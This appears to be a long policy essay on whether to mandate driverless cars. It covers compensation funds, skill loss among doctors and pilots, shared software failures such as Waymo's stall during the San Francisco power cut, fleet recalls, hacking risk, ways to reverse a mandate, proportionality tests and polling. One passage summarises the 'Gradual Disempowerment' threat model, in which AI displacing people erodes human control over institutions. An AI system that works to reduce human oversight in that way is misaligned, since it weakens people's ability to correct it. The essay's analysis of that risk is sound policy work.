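Subsidies can make a mandate fair to people who would pay more for driverless travel, but only after its price has fallen most of the way to the cost of driving. If driverless travel cost 20 cents a mile more than driving, a subsidy of $2,400 a year would cover the difference for someone who drives 12,000 miles a year. On the assumptions used for a driving charge, the deaths that AI would prevent are worth about 13 cents a mile, and the injuries prevented might be enough to make the subsidy worthwhile. If driverless travel cost $4 a mile more, the subsidy would be $48,000 a year, which no government would pay to most of its drivers.

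Exempting poor people from the mandate would be cheaper, but they would still endanger others, and poor neighbourhoods would get the fewest safe cars. Exemptions make more sense for places and vehicles that the technology can't yet handle, such as rural roads and wheelchair vans.

Displaced drivers need income as well as retraining. Benjamin Hyman (2018) found that American workers who lost jobs to foreign competition and got federal retraining and support earned about $50,000 more over ten years than those who didn't, though the yearly advantage eventually disappeared. Wage insurance may suit a 55-year-old trucker better, because it covers part of the lost wages when someone takes a worse-paid job. Hyman and colleagues later found that an American wage insurance scheme got people back to work sooner and seemed to pay for itself.

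Sepulveda's demand that Waymo pay is reasonable if a mandate creates the company's profits. Hatlestad proposes a fee on the miles robotaxis drive without passengers, which made up nearly half of the 121 million miles Waymo drove in California over 18 months. A fee of 10 cents per empty mile would have raised only about $6 million, or $60 for each of 100,000 displaced drivers. A serious fund would need a charge on all driverless miles or money from general taxes.

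Injured people have a different kind of claim. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, imagines an Amish farmer, Jeb, who never flies and loses an arm to debris from an airliner. His risk was one in a million, and compensating him for the injury would take $500,000. A government could pay Jeb $500,000 after the accident, or pay everyone under the flight path 50 cents beforehand and give Jeb nothing more. Both schemes have the same expected value, so if only prospects matter, a risk-neutral person has no reason to prefer the first. Endörfer considers it callous to tell Jeb that the 50 cents was all he was owed.

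Frick's defenders could reply that there is also a duty to help people in Jeb's position. Endörfer answers that if this duty covers only emergency care, Jeb is still far worse off than he needs to be. If it covers the full $500,000, judging by outcomes would also permit air travel, so Frick's approach loses its main advantage of not forbidding useful activities just because they will hurt someone.

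A no-fault fund could pay people injured by driverless cars, Jeb's counterparts on the road, what they are owed without making them prove which part of the software was defective. The United States has compensated people for vaccine injuries this way since 1988, using a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. If road deaths fell to a fifth of their 2024 level, paying $2 million for each death would cost about half a cent per mile driven. Companies with worse crash records should pay more into the fund, or it would weaken their incentive to improve.

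Endörfer cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's definition of full compensation, which leaves someone no worse off than if the harmful act had never happened. No fund can do that for the dead, but money could more plausibly compensate people for living with a higher risk. At the value that US transport regulators place on preventing a death, the 200,000 people whose risk rises from 10 to 12 would each be owed about $260 a year. Workers accept danger pay on similar terms, but they can turn the job down. A legislature could offer the $260 to people willing to give up driving and let the rest keep their cars. Where an exemption would not protect people, as with pedestrians whom the cars fail to detect, the manufacturer should have to fix the fault before the law requires anyone to use its cars.

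## Lost skills, shared failures and the ability to reverse a mandate

All the safety evidence so far comes from places where people can still do the task. When a Waymo stops in the wrong lane, human drivers steer around it and its passenger can call an Uber. A mandate would gradually remove that backup, so results under the mandate could be worse than the record used to justify it. People could lose skills they no longer use. A failure that disables many copies of a system at once could leave nobody able to take over. Roads, schools and factories could also adapt to the machines until returning to human control became very expensive.

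### Doctors who got used to AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the search. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

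Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the software arrived and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

On the days with AI, the rate was 25.3 percent. The same doctors had done at least as well a few months earlier without AI, but someone who looked only at the later months would conclude that the AI raised detection from 22.4 to 25.3 percent. If relying on a machine makes people worse at working without it, later comparisons will overstate the machine's benefit, and a legislature could mandate an AI because it outperforms people whose skills it has weakened.

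The study has serious limits. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, so the mix of patients or the pace of work may have changed. The detection rate fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which could partly be because their earlier rates were high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed. Three months is also a short time to forget a skill practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused without the AI, which should be easier to reverse than forgetting.

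A Norwegian trial tested how doctors perform after AI assistance is removed. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
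| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. But the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could hide a loss.

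Other studies are more encouraging. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes three years of data from a single centre, where detection without AI did not decline and the better doctors improved, although the research team included developers of the software. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with AI later did better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. On balance, doctors who use AI for part of their work may do worse without it for a while. There is little sign so far of permanent damage, though nobody has tested doctors who gave up unaided work for ten years.

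### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airlines have relied on automation for much longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away their automated aids. The pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, could mostly still control the aircraft and read the instruments. They had much more trouble keeping track of where they were and working out what had gone wrong:

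- Only one pilot got through the navigation test without a significant error, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach.
- When an altimeter failed, 12 of the 16 followed it until they were more than 300 feet off course vertically, although other altimeters in the cockpit were working.
- When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and eight of those set it off at least four times.

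Casner and colleagues had no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation, so they could not show that automation caused these errors. But pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, which fits the researchers' explanation that pilots stay sharp by following what the automation is doing. Practice may not be a simple cure, since pilots who said their airline training covered puzzling instrument readings coped no better with the failures.

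Pilots' hand-flying skills can deteriorate too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) reports a test of 126 airline pilots in which long-haul crews, who make few landings, flew a manual approach less precisely than short-haul crews. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did.

If driving is similar, people who stopped driving might remember how to steer long after they had become bad at spotting hazards. People who grew up under a ban would never have learned to drive. If people normally learn at 17, almost nobody under 37 would have driven twenty years after a ban began.

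### One fault in every car

Human errors are mostly independent. If 100,000 drivers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a dangerous mistake on a given day, about ten will make one, and the chance that more than thirty will is below one in a million. Now suppose 100,000 cars run identical software, and each day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a shared fault makes all of them fail. The average is still ten failures a day, but all 100,000 cars fail together about once every 27 years, and crash statistics collected before the first such failure would show no sign of the risk.

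Human errors are partly correlated, since ice or a holiday weekend can affect thousands of drivers at once. But people react differently to the same ice, whereas copies of a program tend to react alike.

San Francisco had a mild common failure on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, as Fortune (2025) reported. Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to a California regulator:

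1. Around noon, some traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and for several hours they coped.
2. At about 3 pm, the company began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power.
3. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to cross rose far above normal. Because a car waits for the answer, some sat at intersections and added to the congestion.
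4. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and started parking the cars or bringing them back.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. The cars resumed driving on their own after more than 96 percent of these stops, some of which had ordinary causes such as traffic. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

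It is sensible for one uncertain car to ask remote staff for confirmation, but hundreds of cars depended on the same staff. If staff can answer ten requests a minute and fifteen arrive, 300 requests are waiting after an hour. Testing one car at a time would not reveal this backlog. Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, noted in a commentary that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one could require moving another first.

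The delays affected emergency services. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). San Francisco told the regulator about three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that mobile networks also failed, and that hundreds of stalled cars could be dangerous in an earthquake or fire. The city and Waymo agreed at a later city hearing that first responders were having to move too many disabled cars, according to a summary by the county transport authority (SFCTA).

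Most vehicles in San Francisco still had human drivers that evening. If a mandate had required self-driving cars, every car might have been waiting for an answer. The company did fix the problem quickly by sending information about power cuts to the whole fleet. This is an advantage of identical cars over human drivers, who can't all be corrected overnight.

A quick update does not always work, though. In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars, all of which had software that could miss freeway closures and construction zones (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). Some had driven past ramp-closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Five months later, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars for entering closed freeway lanes and, in a separate recall on the same day,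 for not staying stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Hale (*Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, 2026) counts 11 entries into closed lanes and says the cars are staying off freeways until Waymo has a final fix.

### Attacks

An attacker can choose the worst moment and try to attack every car at once, whereas accidental faults occur at random. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a moving Jeep over the internet, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The researchers could have attacked many of those vehicles in the same way.

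Attackers have better tools now than they did then, because AI models can help them find weaknesses in software. If they can reach the computers that send out a fleet's updates, they may not need to break into any car. Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first, and it is unclear which side will gain more.

### How a mandate becomes hard to undo

Suppose Phoenix banned human driving and regretted it fifteen years later. The council could repeal the ban quickly, but by then most driving schools would have closed, insurers would have little recent data for pricing human drivers, and manufacturers might no longer make cars with steering wheels. Engineers might have replaced traffic lights with electronic signals that only cars can read. Americans own roughly 290 million vehicles and buy about 16 million new ones a year, so replacing a national fleet would take around eighteen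 years at that rate.

Losing a profession can also make a mandate hard to reverse. If hospitals stop hiring radiologists, students will stop training in radiology. Restoring the profession would mean training each new radiologist for about a decade, and the trainees would need experienced radiologists to teach them. Courts might find it easier to return to human decisions, because judges would still be hearing other kinds of cases.

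*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a much broader argument about lock-in. Governments and economies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and people have less power to make them. This could happen through many small, reasonable-looking steps without any hostile AI, and Kulveit and colleagues think it could end in an existential catastrophe. A driving mandate would be a very small step of this kind, because truck drivers replaced by self-driving trucks could no longer bring a country to a halt by striking.

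*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that this scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh both assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because people who see themselves losing jobs and power can vote, sue and strike while they still have some of both. They could also use AI to notice the loss and organise against it. This objection is stronger for a single mandate, which voters can see and argue about, than for a market where alternatives slowly disappear.

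### How likely a disaster has to be

A simple calculation can compare steady gains with a rare disaster. If a mandate saves S lives in a normal year, a common failure would kill D people, and its yearly probability is p, then the expected gain is S − pD. The two sides balance when p = S/D. For a mandate that saves 30,000 lives a year and a failure that would kill one million:

30,000 / 1,000,000 = 3 percent a year

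At that probability, there would be about a 60 percent chance of at least one such failure in thirty years.

One million deaths is an extreme assumption. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so at an average of 30 mph about 12.6 million vehicles are moving at any moment. Killing a million people would take about one death for every 13 moving vehicles. Cars that froze would not kill that many people, but an attacker who made them accelerate might. If the toll were 100,000 deaths instead, the break-even probability would rise to 30 percent.

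Society can also change D in advance. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Arrangement | Lives saved in a normal year | Expected deaths per failure | Break-even yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system and no backup | 30,000 | 1,000,000 | 3% |
| People keep a tenth of the driving, which halves the deaths | 27,000 | 500,000 | 5.4% |
| Four suppliers, each causing a quarter of the deaths | 30,000 | 250,000 | 3% for each supplier |
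| Four suppliers whose cars can cover for one another | 30,000 | 100,000 | 7.5% for each supplier |
| A safe stop that works in nine failures out of ten | 30,000 | 118,000 | 25% |

Dividing the cars among four suppliers makes each failure a quarter of the size but creates four chances of a disaster, so the expected deaths stay the same. The benefit is that the cars still working can carry patients and food while the others are out of action. That benefit disappears if all four suppliers depend on the same mobile network, maps or chips. Elon Musk said that the San Francisco power cut had not affected Tesla's robotaxis (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*). This is weak evidence for relying on several suppliers, because Tesla's cars there still had people behind the wheel.

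The safe stop does best in the table because it turns most collisions into standstills. I assumed a standstill would still kill 20,000 people, for example by blocking ambulances, so the expected toll is 0.9 × 20,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 118,000. The stop has to work without a network connection and be separate from the driving software, or one attack could disable both. It should also get cars out of the traffic lane where possible.

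The hardest number to estimate is p. Waymo's 271 million miles provide a lot of evidence about ordinary crashes but very little about shared failures, because evidence about those depends on how long the whole system has run. Waymo has carried the public without drivers for about six years. By the rule of three, six years without a catastrophe shows only that the yearly probability is below about 50 percent. Lowering that limit to 3 percent would take a hundred years without a catastrophe, and would assume that the software and the attackers stayed the same. The early years are also a poor guide because attackers have less reason to target a few thousand taxis than a whole country's cars.

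Smaller failures might help us estimate p. The June recall was Waymo's fourth in 28 months, according to WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026), which is about 1.7 a year. If one such fault in fifty became a catastrophe once everyone depended on the cars, p would be about 3.4 percent, just above the break-even point. If one in five hundred did, p would be 0.34 percent and the mandate would look excellent. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. Reducing the damage a failure could do therefore makes more sense than waiting for a good estimate of its probability.

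### Keeping a way back

One remedy is to keep enough people in practice. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in 2006 and brought it back in 2015, partly because of worries about attacks on GPS. Ambulance, fire, bus and delivery drivers could form a driving reserve, with yearly training and vehicles that have a manual mode. That wouldn't get commuters to work, but it could keep hospitals and food shops supplied.

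A reserve like this needs firm rules. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from Europe's aviation regulator, encourages airlines to let pilots practise flying by hand, but the advice isn't binding. Some airlines require full automation except for take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever they can. The Polish study also suggests that practice alone may not be enough, since its doctors still did almost half their colonoscopies without AI. Regulators should therefore test how well people perform without the machine, including at diagnosing unfamiliar faults, and not just count their hours of practice.

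Withdrawing human control in stages would preserve skills and equipment for longer. If a state banned human driving in one city first, drivers and vehicles from elsewhere could come in when the system failed. With a recall every seven months or so, a two-year stage would probably reveal several shared faults, but it would be much too short to reveal a disaster that happens once in fifty years.

Legislators could also make the mandate expire on a set date unless they voted to renew it. The US ban on many semi-automatic rifles lapsed this way in 2004, after ten years, and people could buy and use those rifles again at once. But if nobody could drive when a ban on human driving came up for renewal, legislators would have little choice about renewing it. An expiry date is much more useful if the law also requires a minimum number of trained drivers and vehicles they can drive until then.

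The law could set conditions that automatically restore human control, so that officials don't have to admit a mistake before acting. These might include a rate of serious crashes above the rate when humans drove, a failure that disables a tenth of the fleet for more than six hours, or a security hole that the company can't close within a set time. The human crash rate could become outdated, because a country that bans human driving stops collecting data on it. Allowing people to keep driving in a few places would provide a current comparison.

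Triggers also need rules for ending the suspension. In its filing about the power cut, Waymo asked the regulator to let staff reinstate suspended permits in most cases without a vote by the commissioners. That is reasonable for a taxi service that people can do without. Under a mandate, the pressure to reinstate a faulty system would be far greater, because every day of suspension would leave people stranded. California could bar Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 with little disruption, since everyone else could still drive on them. A regulator can credibly threaten to switch off a compulsory system only if people have another way to travel.

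## How and when to introduce a mandate, and who should decide

Courts in Germany, Canada and much of Europe use a proportionality test to judge laws that restrict people's rights. A law has to pass four steps:

1. **Legitimate aim:** the law pursues a goal that the state may pursue.
2. **Suitability:** it helps to achieve that goal.
3. **Necessity:** no gentler measure would achieve the goal as well.
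4. **Balance:** the gain justifies what people lose.

American courts would probably apply a less demanding test to a ban on human driving. A federal appeals court ruled in *Miller v. Reed* (1999) that Americans have no fundamental right to drive, and courts usually uphold a law that restricts no fundamental right if it is rationally connected to a legitimate goal. A driving ban in Arizona could therefore be lawful but still be a bad law, so the four steps are useful there as a checklist for legislators.

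A ban on human driving would easily pass the first step, because preventing road deaths is a legitimate aim. Courts tend to be more willing than Mill was to let the state protect people from themselves. In 1982 Germany's Constitutional Court upheld compulsory motorcycle helmets, partly because a rider with a serious head injury also burdens other people.

Suitability depends on the place. Waymo's record suggests that a ban on human driving would reduce injuries on city streets in Phoenix, but it provides almost no evidence about snowy country roads, so a nationwide ban could fail this step even if a local one passed. Necessity is harder to satisfy, because people may switch to self-driving cars without being forced and other laws can make human driving safer.

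### How many lives a ban would add

Suppose 40,000 people a year would die on the roads if humans did all the driving, which is close to the American toll, and that an AI cuts the risk of death per mile by 80 percent. If people choose the AI for 70 percent of their miles, 12,000 people a year would still die in human-driven miles and 5,600 in AI-driven miles, for a total of 17,600. Banning human driving would lower the total to 8,000, saving 9,600 lives a year.

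Suppose the state first requires speed limiters and alcohol locks in every car that people still drive, and these cut the remaining human risk by 40 percent. They would save 4,800 of the 9,600 lives, so the ban would save only the other 4,800.

In general, the ban saves an additional D(1 − u)(r − m) lives. D is the number of deaths if everyone drove, u is the share of miles that people hand over voluntarily, r is the AI's reduction in risk, and m is the reduction from the milder measures. The table changes one assumption at a time.

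| Assumption | Deaths after voluntary uptake | Lives saved by limiters and locks | Further lives saved by a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 17,600 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Uptake of 50% | 24,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Uptake of 90% | 11,200 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| AI cuts risk by only 50% | 26,000 | 4,800 | 1,200 |
| Limiters and locks cut risk by only 20% | 17,600 | 2,400 | 7,200 |
| Remaining drivers have twice the average risk | 29,600 | 9,600 | 12,000 |
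| Remaining drivers have half the average risk | 11,600 | 2,400 | 1,200 |

The figures in all the rows are based on the assumptions that people travel as far as before and that the AI is equally safe whether few or many people use it. The 80 percent figure is also unproven for deaths.

The 40 percent figure for limiters and locks is plausible in theory. Carsten and Tate estimated that a speed limiter drivers could not override would prevent 37 percent of fatal accidents in Britain, and drunk-driving crashes account for 30 percent of US road deaths. But the two groups overlap, because many drunk drivers also speed. There is also no passive alcohol detector good enough for every car yet, and Americans got rid of the much simpler seat-belt interlock within fourteen months.

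The R Street Institute argues that a ban may be unnecessary because the sensors in driverless cars are spreading to ordinary ones, which it expects to become nearly as safe. If it is right, m approaches r and a ban adds almost nothing. Its forecast seems optimistic so far, since newer cars closed only a little of the gap with Waymo in the Swiss Re study.

The table's last two rows matter most. If drunk people take driverless taxis home and careful enthusiasts keep driving, a ban would save 1,200 more lives. If cautious people switch and reckless ones don't, a ban would save 12,000 more. Nobody can tell which will happen until people have had several years to choose, and that is a good reason not to start with a ban.

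A court might still find a ban necessary. Germany's Constitutional Court generally treats a restriction as unnecessary only if a gentler one would work equally well, and limiters that leave 4,800 extra deaths would not. Canada's Supreme Court is slightly more open to alternatives, asking whether they would achieve the aim in a real and substantial way. It used that test in 2009 when it upheld compulsory photographs on driving licences, over the objections of Hutterites whose faith forbids having their picture taken. Under either approach, the court would then have to weigh the 4,800 deaths against what drivers would lose.

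### Weighing the last third of drivers

Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so the remaining 30 percent is roughly a trillion miles. US transport regulators value preventing a death at $13 million, so saving 4,800 lives is worth about 6 cents for each of those miles, or about $750 a year for someone who drives 12,000 miles. If half the dead would be the drivers themselves, someone who accepts Mill's principle would count only the other half, or about 3 cents a mile.

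By that stage, the bored commuters would have switched. The people still driving would be those who value driving most, can't afford the alternative, or live where the alternative works badly. As more people switch, the gain from a ban shrinks and the average burden on those it affects probably grows.

In *A Future without Human Driving*, Seidman and Gaon (2020) say they think less human driving would be good for society overall, but they treat some of what would be lost as reason to introduce a ban gradually. They point out that a driving licence is probably the most widely held government permit and that the road is one of the few places where nearly everyone has to accommodate everyone else. The second point is weaker because, as they also observe, drivers feel anonymous and behave in ways they wouldn't face to face.

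If a ban would save 4,800 lives a year, a legislature could reasonably decide that this outweighs the loss to drivers, provided it dealt with cost and access. A ban would be much harder to justify if it would save 1,200 lives a year and most of the remaining drivers were already careful.

### From permission to a full ban

The mildest policy is to permit driverless cars and leave the choice to travellers. The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one* complains that public debate keeps swinging between bans and mandates, when a government can allow something good without requiring it. On the starting assumptions, permission alone would save 22,400 lives a year once uptake reached 70 percent, more than twice as many as a ban on human driving would then add.

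Insurance could encourage more people to switch to self-driving cars, because insurers can charge human drivers for the extra crashes they cause. But insurers charge only for what they expect to pay out. Many American states require as little as $25,000 of cover per injured person, so premiums reflect only a small part of the harm when a driver kills someone. Premiums for human drivers may even fall as other cars become safer, because fewer bad drivers will run into them. Charging human drivers per mile could make up the difference, and a government could return the money to people on low incomes.

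The next step is to reserve particular places for AI. R Street suggests starting with tolls on human-driven cars in congested districts such as Manhattan, then reserving some of those districts or roads for self-driving vehicles. People from outside could leave their cars at the edge and continue in a driverless one. An AI-only zone would show whether cars that coordinate are safer, and anyone who disliked it could drive elsewhere. The first zones should be on streets where self-driving cars already have a long record. An AI-only freeway lane would make little sense in California while Waymo is not allowed to use the state's freeways.

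Restricting high-risk drivers is more coercive but affects far fewer people. In the earlier Phoenix example, banning the riskiest fifth of drivers achieved three-quarters of the gain from banning everyone. Crash records are a poor way to identify such drivers, but a conviction for drunk or very fast driving is better evidence, and courts can already take away a licence for it. Many American states let people with suspended licences keep driving to work because they might otherwise lose their jobs. Where a driverless car can take them at a reasonable price, that reason no longer applies, and courts could suspend dangerous drivers' licences sooner and for longer. This may be the most useful early step a state could take, and it requires no new theory about risk to others.

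Bhargava and Berkey would go further and ban new human-driven cars while letting people keep the ones they own. Replacing the American fleet would take about eighteen years. If the human share of driving fell evenly over that time, the policy would save about half as many lives in those years as an immediate ban. It would also let people finish paying for their cars, since R Street put the typical car loan at nearly 70 months. A less strict version would require every new car to be able to drive itself but still let the owner take over.

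A full ban is the last resort. It would be easiest to justify if many people were still dying after the earlier steps, almost everyone had an affordable substitute, and the remaining drivers were clearly more dangerous than the AI.

### The cost of waiting

Caution also does harm, and the best-known attempt to calculate that harm comes from RAND. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) project yearly road deaths with and without self-driving cars. The results depend on when the cars arrive, how safe they are at first, how fast they improve, how quickly people adopt them, how much people travel and how safe ordinary cars become.

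RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their 500 scenarios:

| | Early start | Late start |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety compared with human drivers at that point | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Years until they do 80% of driving | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the first scenario, the cars become about 90 percent safer than human drivers by 2035. Waiting until they are nearly perfect therefore results in about 520,000 more deaths, even though people adopt the better cars faster. Introducing the cars early saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios, though not always in the short run.

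Kalra and Groves assumed that cars improve faster when they drive more. Waymo's history suggests that they need less driving to improve than one might expect. Its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 271 million miles, which Americans together drive in about 45 minutes. This weakens the case for selling cars that are only 10 percent safer, since a company can apparently do much better with a small fleet, but it doesn't weaken the case against demanding perfection.

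The model also leaves out public reaction. Kalra warned that one crash could cause a backlash that stopped the industry, and thought the best time to introduce the cars was probably between "better than average" and "nearly perfect". Kalra's spouse had co-founded Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, although RAND says this did not influence the work.

These results don't justify an early mandate. In RAND's early scenario, people switch voluntarily and take forty years to hand over 80 percent of their driving. If the AI were only 10 percent safer than the average driver, forcing everyone to use it at once would save at most 4,000 of 40,000 lives. A driver with half the average risk would nearly double her risk by switching, from 0.5 to 0.9 of the average, and a mandate would take away her choice to refuse. Limiters and locks that cut human drivers' risk by 40 percent would save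 far more lives than such an AI, and replacing those safer drivers with it would increase deaths.

Allowing self-driving cars early also provides the evidence needed to decide whether to make them compulsory. Governments can see how the cars perform outside the first few cities and who keeps driving, and they can withdraw permission more easily than a mandate.

But once the AI is good enough, delaying a mandate also leads to avoidable deaths. In the starting case, even with limiters and locks in place, each year without a ban results in 4,800 additional deaths. A legislature that delays should be able to say what it expects to learn. It could reasonably wait until 2027 to find out whether Waymo has fewer fatal crashes, but waiting another ten years after every important question had been answered would be hard to defend to the victims' families.

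### How much evidence to demand

Thomas (2017), in *Is Society Ready for Driverless cars?*, suggested one possible rule, which is to license a new model only with 99 percent confidence that it is at least as safe as an average human driver in all road and traffic conditions. Waymo easily meets that level of confidence for injury crashes on the streets where it operates, but not for fatal ones. If its cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, they would be expected to have had about six fatal crashes by June 2026, with a 6 percent chance of two or fewer. That gives about 94 percent confidence that they are at least as safe, and only on city streets.

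Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher benchmark than the average driver. Its safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which excludes drunk and reckless ones. A legislature that wants to force careful people to give up driving should use a similar benchmark, because a car that is only safer than the average driver could put them in more danger. It should also ask for separate results for each type of road and for pedestrians, children and disabled people.

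Someone other than the supplier has to produce those results. Even the insurance institute had to rely on Waymo's own data. Before a mandate, every supplier should have to report its mileage, crashes and software changes to a public agency and let the agency inspect the original logs. This would be popular. FOX 4's *Poll* (2026) reports that 80 to 83 percent of people surveyed in Austin, Dallas and Houston wanted companies to report every collision to the government. An advocacy group ran the survey, but it is hard to think of a good argument against requiring these reports.

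### Who may decide

A company has no authority to take away its customers' steering wheels, no matter how many lives that might save. It is less clear which public body should decide, because each knows or controls something the others don't.

Cities have to deal with the blocked streets and stuck fire engines, but they often have little power over self-driving cars. In California, state agencies regulate the cars. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes the city seeking federal help after traffic jams on the Fourth of July and the earlier power cut. A city could sensibly create an AI-only district, much as cities already close streets to cars. A citywide ban on human driving is more troubling, since it would also bind commuters from neighbouring towns who can't vote in the city's elections.

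Regulators are suited to judging whether a system is safe, but they are poorly placed to decide how much freedom people should give up to save a life. In the United States, they probably couldn't ban human driving on their own either. NHTSA, the federal regulator, sets standards for vehicles, while states license drivers. The Supreme Court also ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance. Ending the sale of ordinary cars would surely be such a decision. German constitutional law similarly requires parliament itself to settle essential questions about basic rights.

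An elected legislature should probably choose the aim, the standard of proof and the exemptions, while a regulator certifies each system and suspends it if it gets worse. This division keeps regulators from deciding the moral question and politicians from declaring an untested car safe.

No legislature can get every driver's consent to a ban, so voters' consent has to substitute. A single vote after a terrible crash is weak evidence of that consent. Sweden changes its constitution only when parliament approves the same text twice, with an election in between. A driving ban could follow the same procedure, which would give drivers time to campaign against the ban and legislators time to look at newer data.

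### What the public thinks

Pollsters do not appear to have asked people in 2025 or 2026 whether they would support a ban on human driving. They ask whether to allow driverless cars, and most people are wary even of that. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 Americans, 51 percent opposed driverless taxis in their own city or town and 31 percent supported them. Seventy-one percent wanted more regulation of driverless cars.

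Other polls found similar attitudes. Capitol Fax's *ABATE, Teamsters release polls on driverless taxis* (2026) reports that almost two-thirds of Illinois voters opposed allowing any driverless vehicles, though the Teamsters union, which represents many drivers, released that poll. In Britain, 5,168 adults polled by YouGov (2026) appear to have opposed allowing fully driverless cars on the roads by 62 percent to 20. A University of Texas at Austin survey found that three in four Americans want to be able to take manual control of a self-driving car if something goes wrong, which a mandate without an override would prevent.

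Only 5 percent of Americans have ridden in a driverless car, and 71 percent would be uncomfortable doing so, according to Pew Research Center (2026). The trend in opinion is unclear. Gallup found that the share who consider fully driverless vehicles the safest option fell from 18 percent in 2018 to 13 percent in October 2025. But YouGov found that the share who were enthusiastic about the cars rose from 25 percent in *Driverless Cars* (2025) to 32 percent eight months later, a slightly larger rise than chance would easily explain.

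Some of this distrust rests on a belief that the crash data contradict. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 65 percent of Americans thought a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in than a driverless car, and only 7 percent thought the reverse. The majority is probably wrong about Waymo in the cities where it operates, although they may have had other companies' cars in mind. A legislature shouldn't treat a mistaken belief about crash rates as evidence that the cars are dangerous.

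Distrust should still count for a lot. Being afraid on every journey is a burden, even when the fear is misplaced. People also evade rules they resent, as many car owners did with the interlock. And a government that forced a ban on an unwilling majority would have a weak democratic mandate for it, so it should first let people try the cars and see the evidence. But majority support wouldn't be enough to justify a ban. If 80 percent of voters had stopped driving, they might vote to ban it because they no longer cared about it, and the proportionality test exists partly to protect the other 20 percent.

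### The law in late 2026

Legislators are still arguing about whether to permit driverless cars. Some American states, including New York and Massachusetts, require a licensed driver inside an automated vehicle, while Arizona, California and Texas allow cars with nobody at the wheel. Collins (2026) reports in *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* that a bill on deploying driverless cars in Washington, D.C., failed in committee in November. Council members and activists were worried about jobs and public safety.

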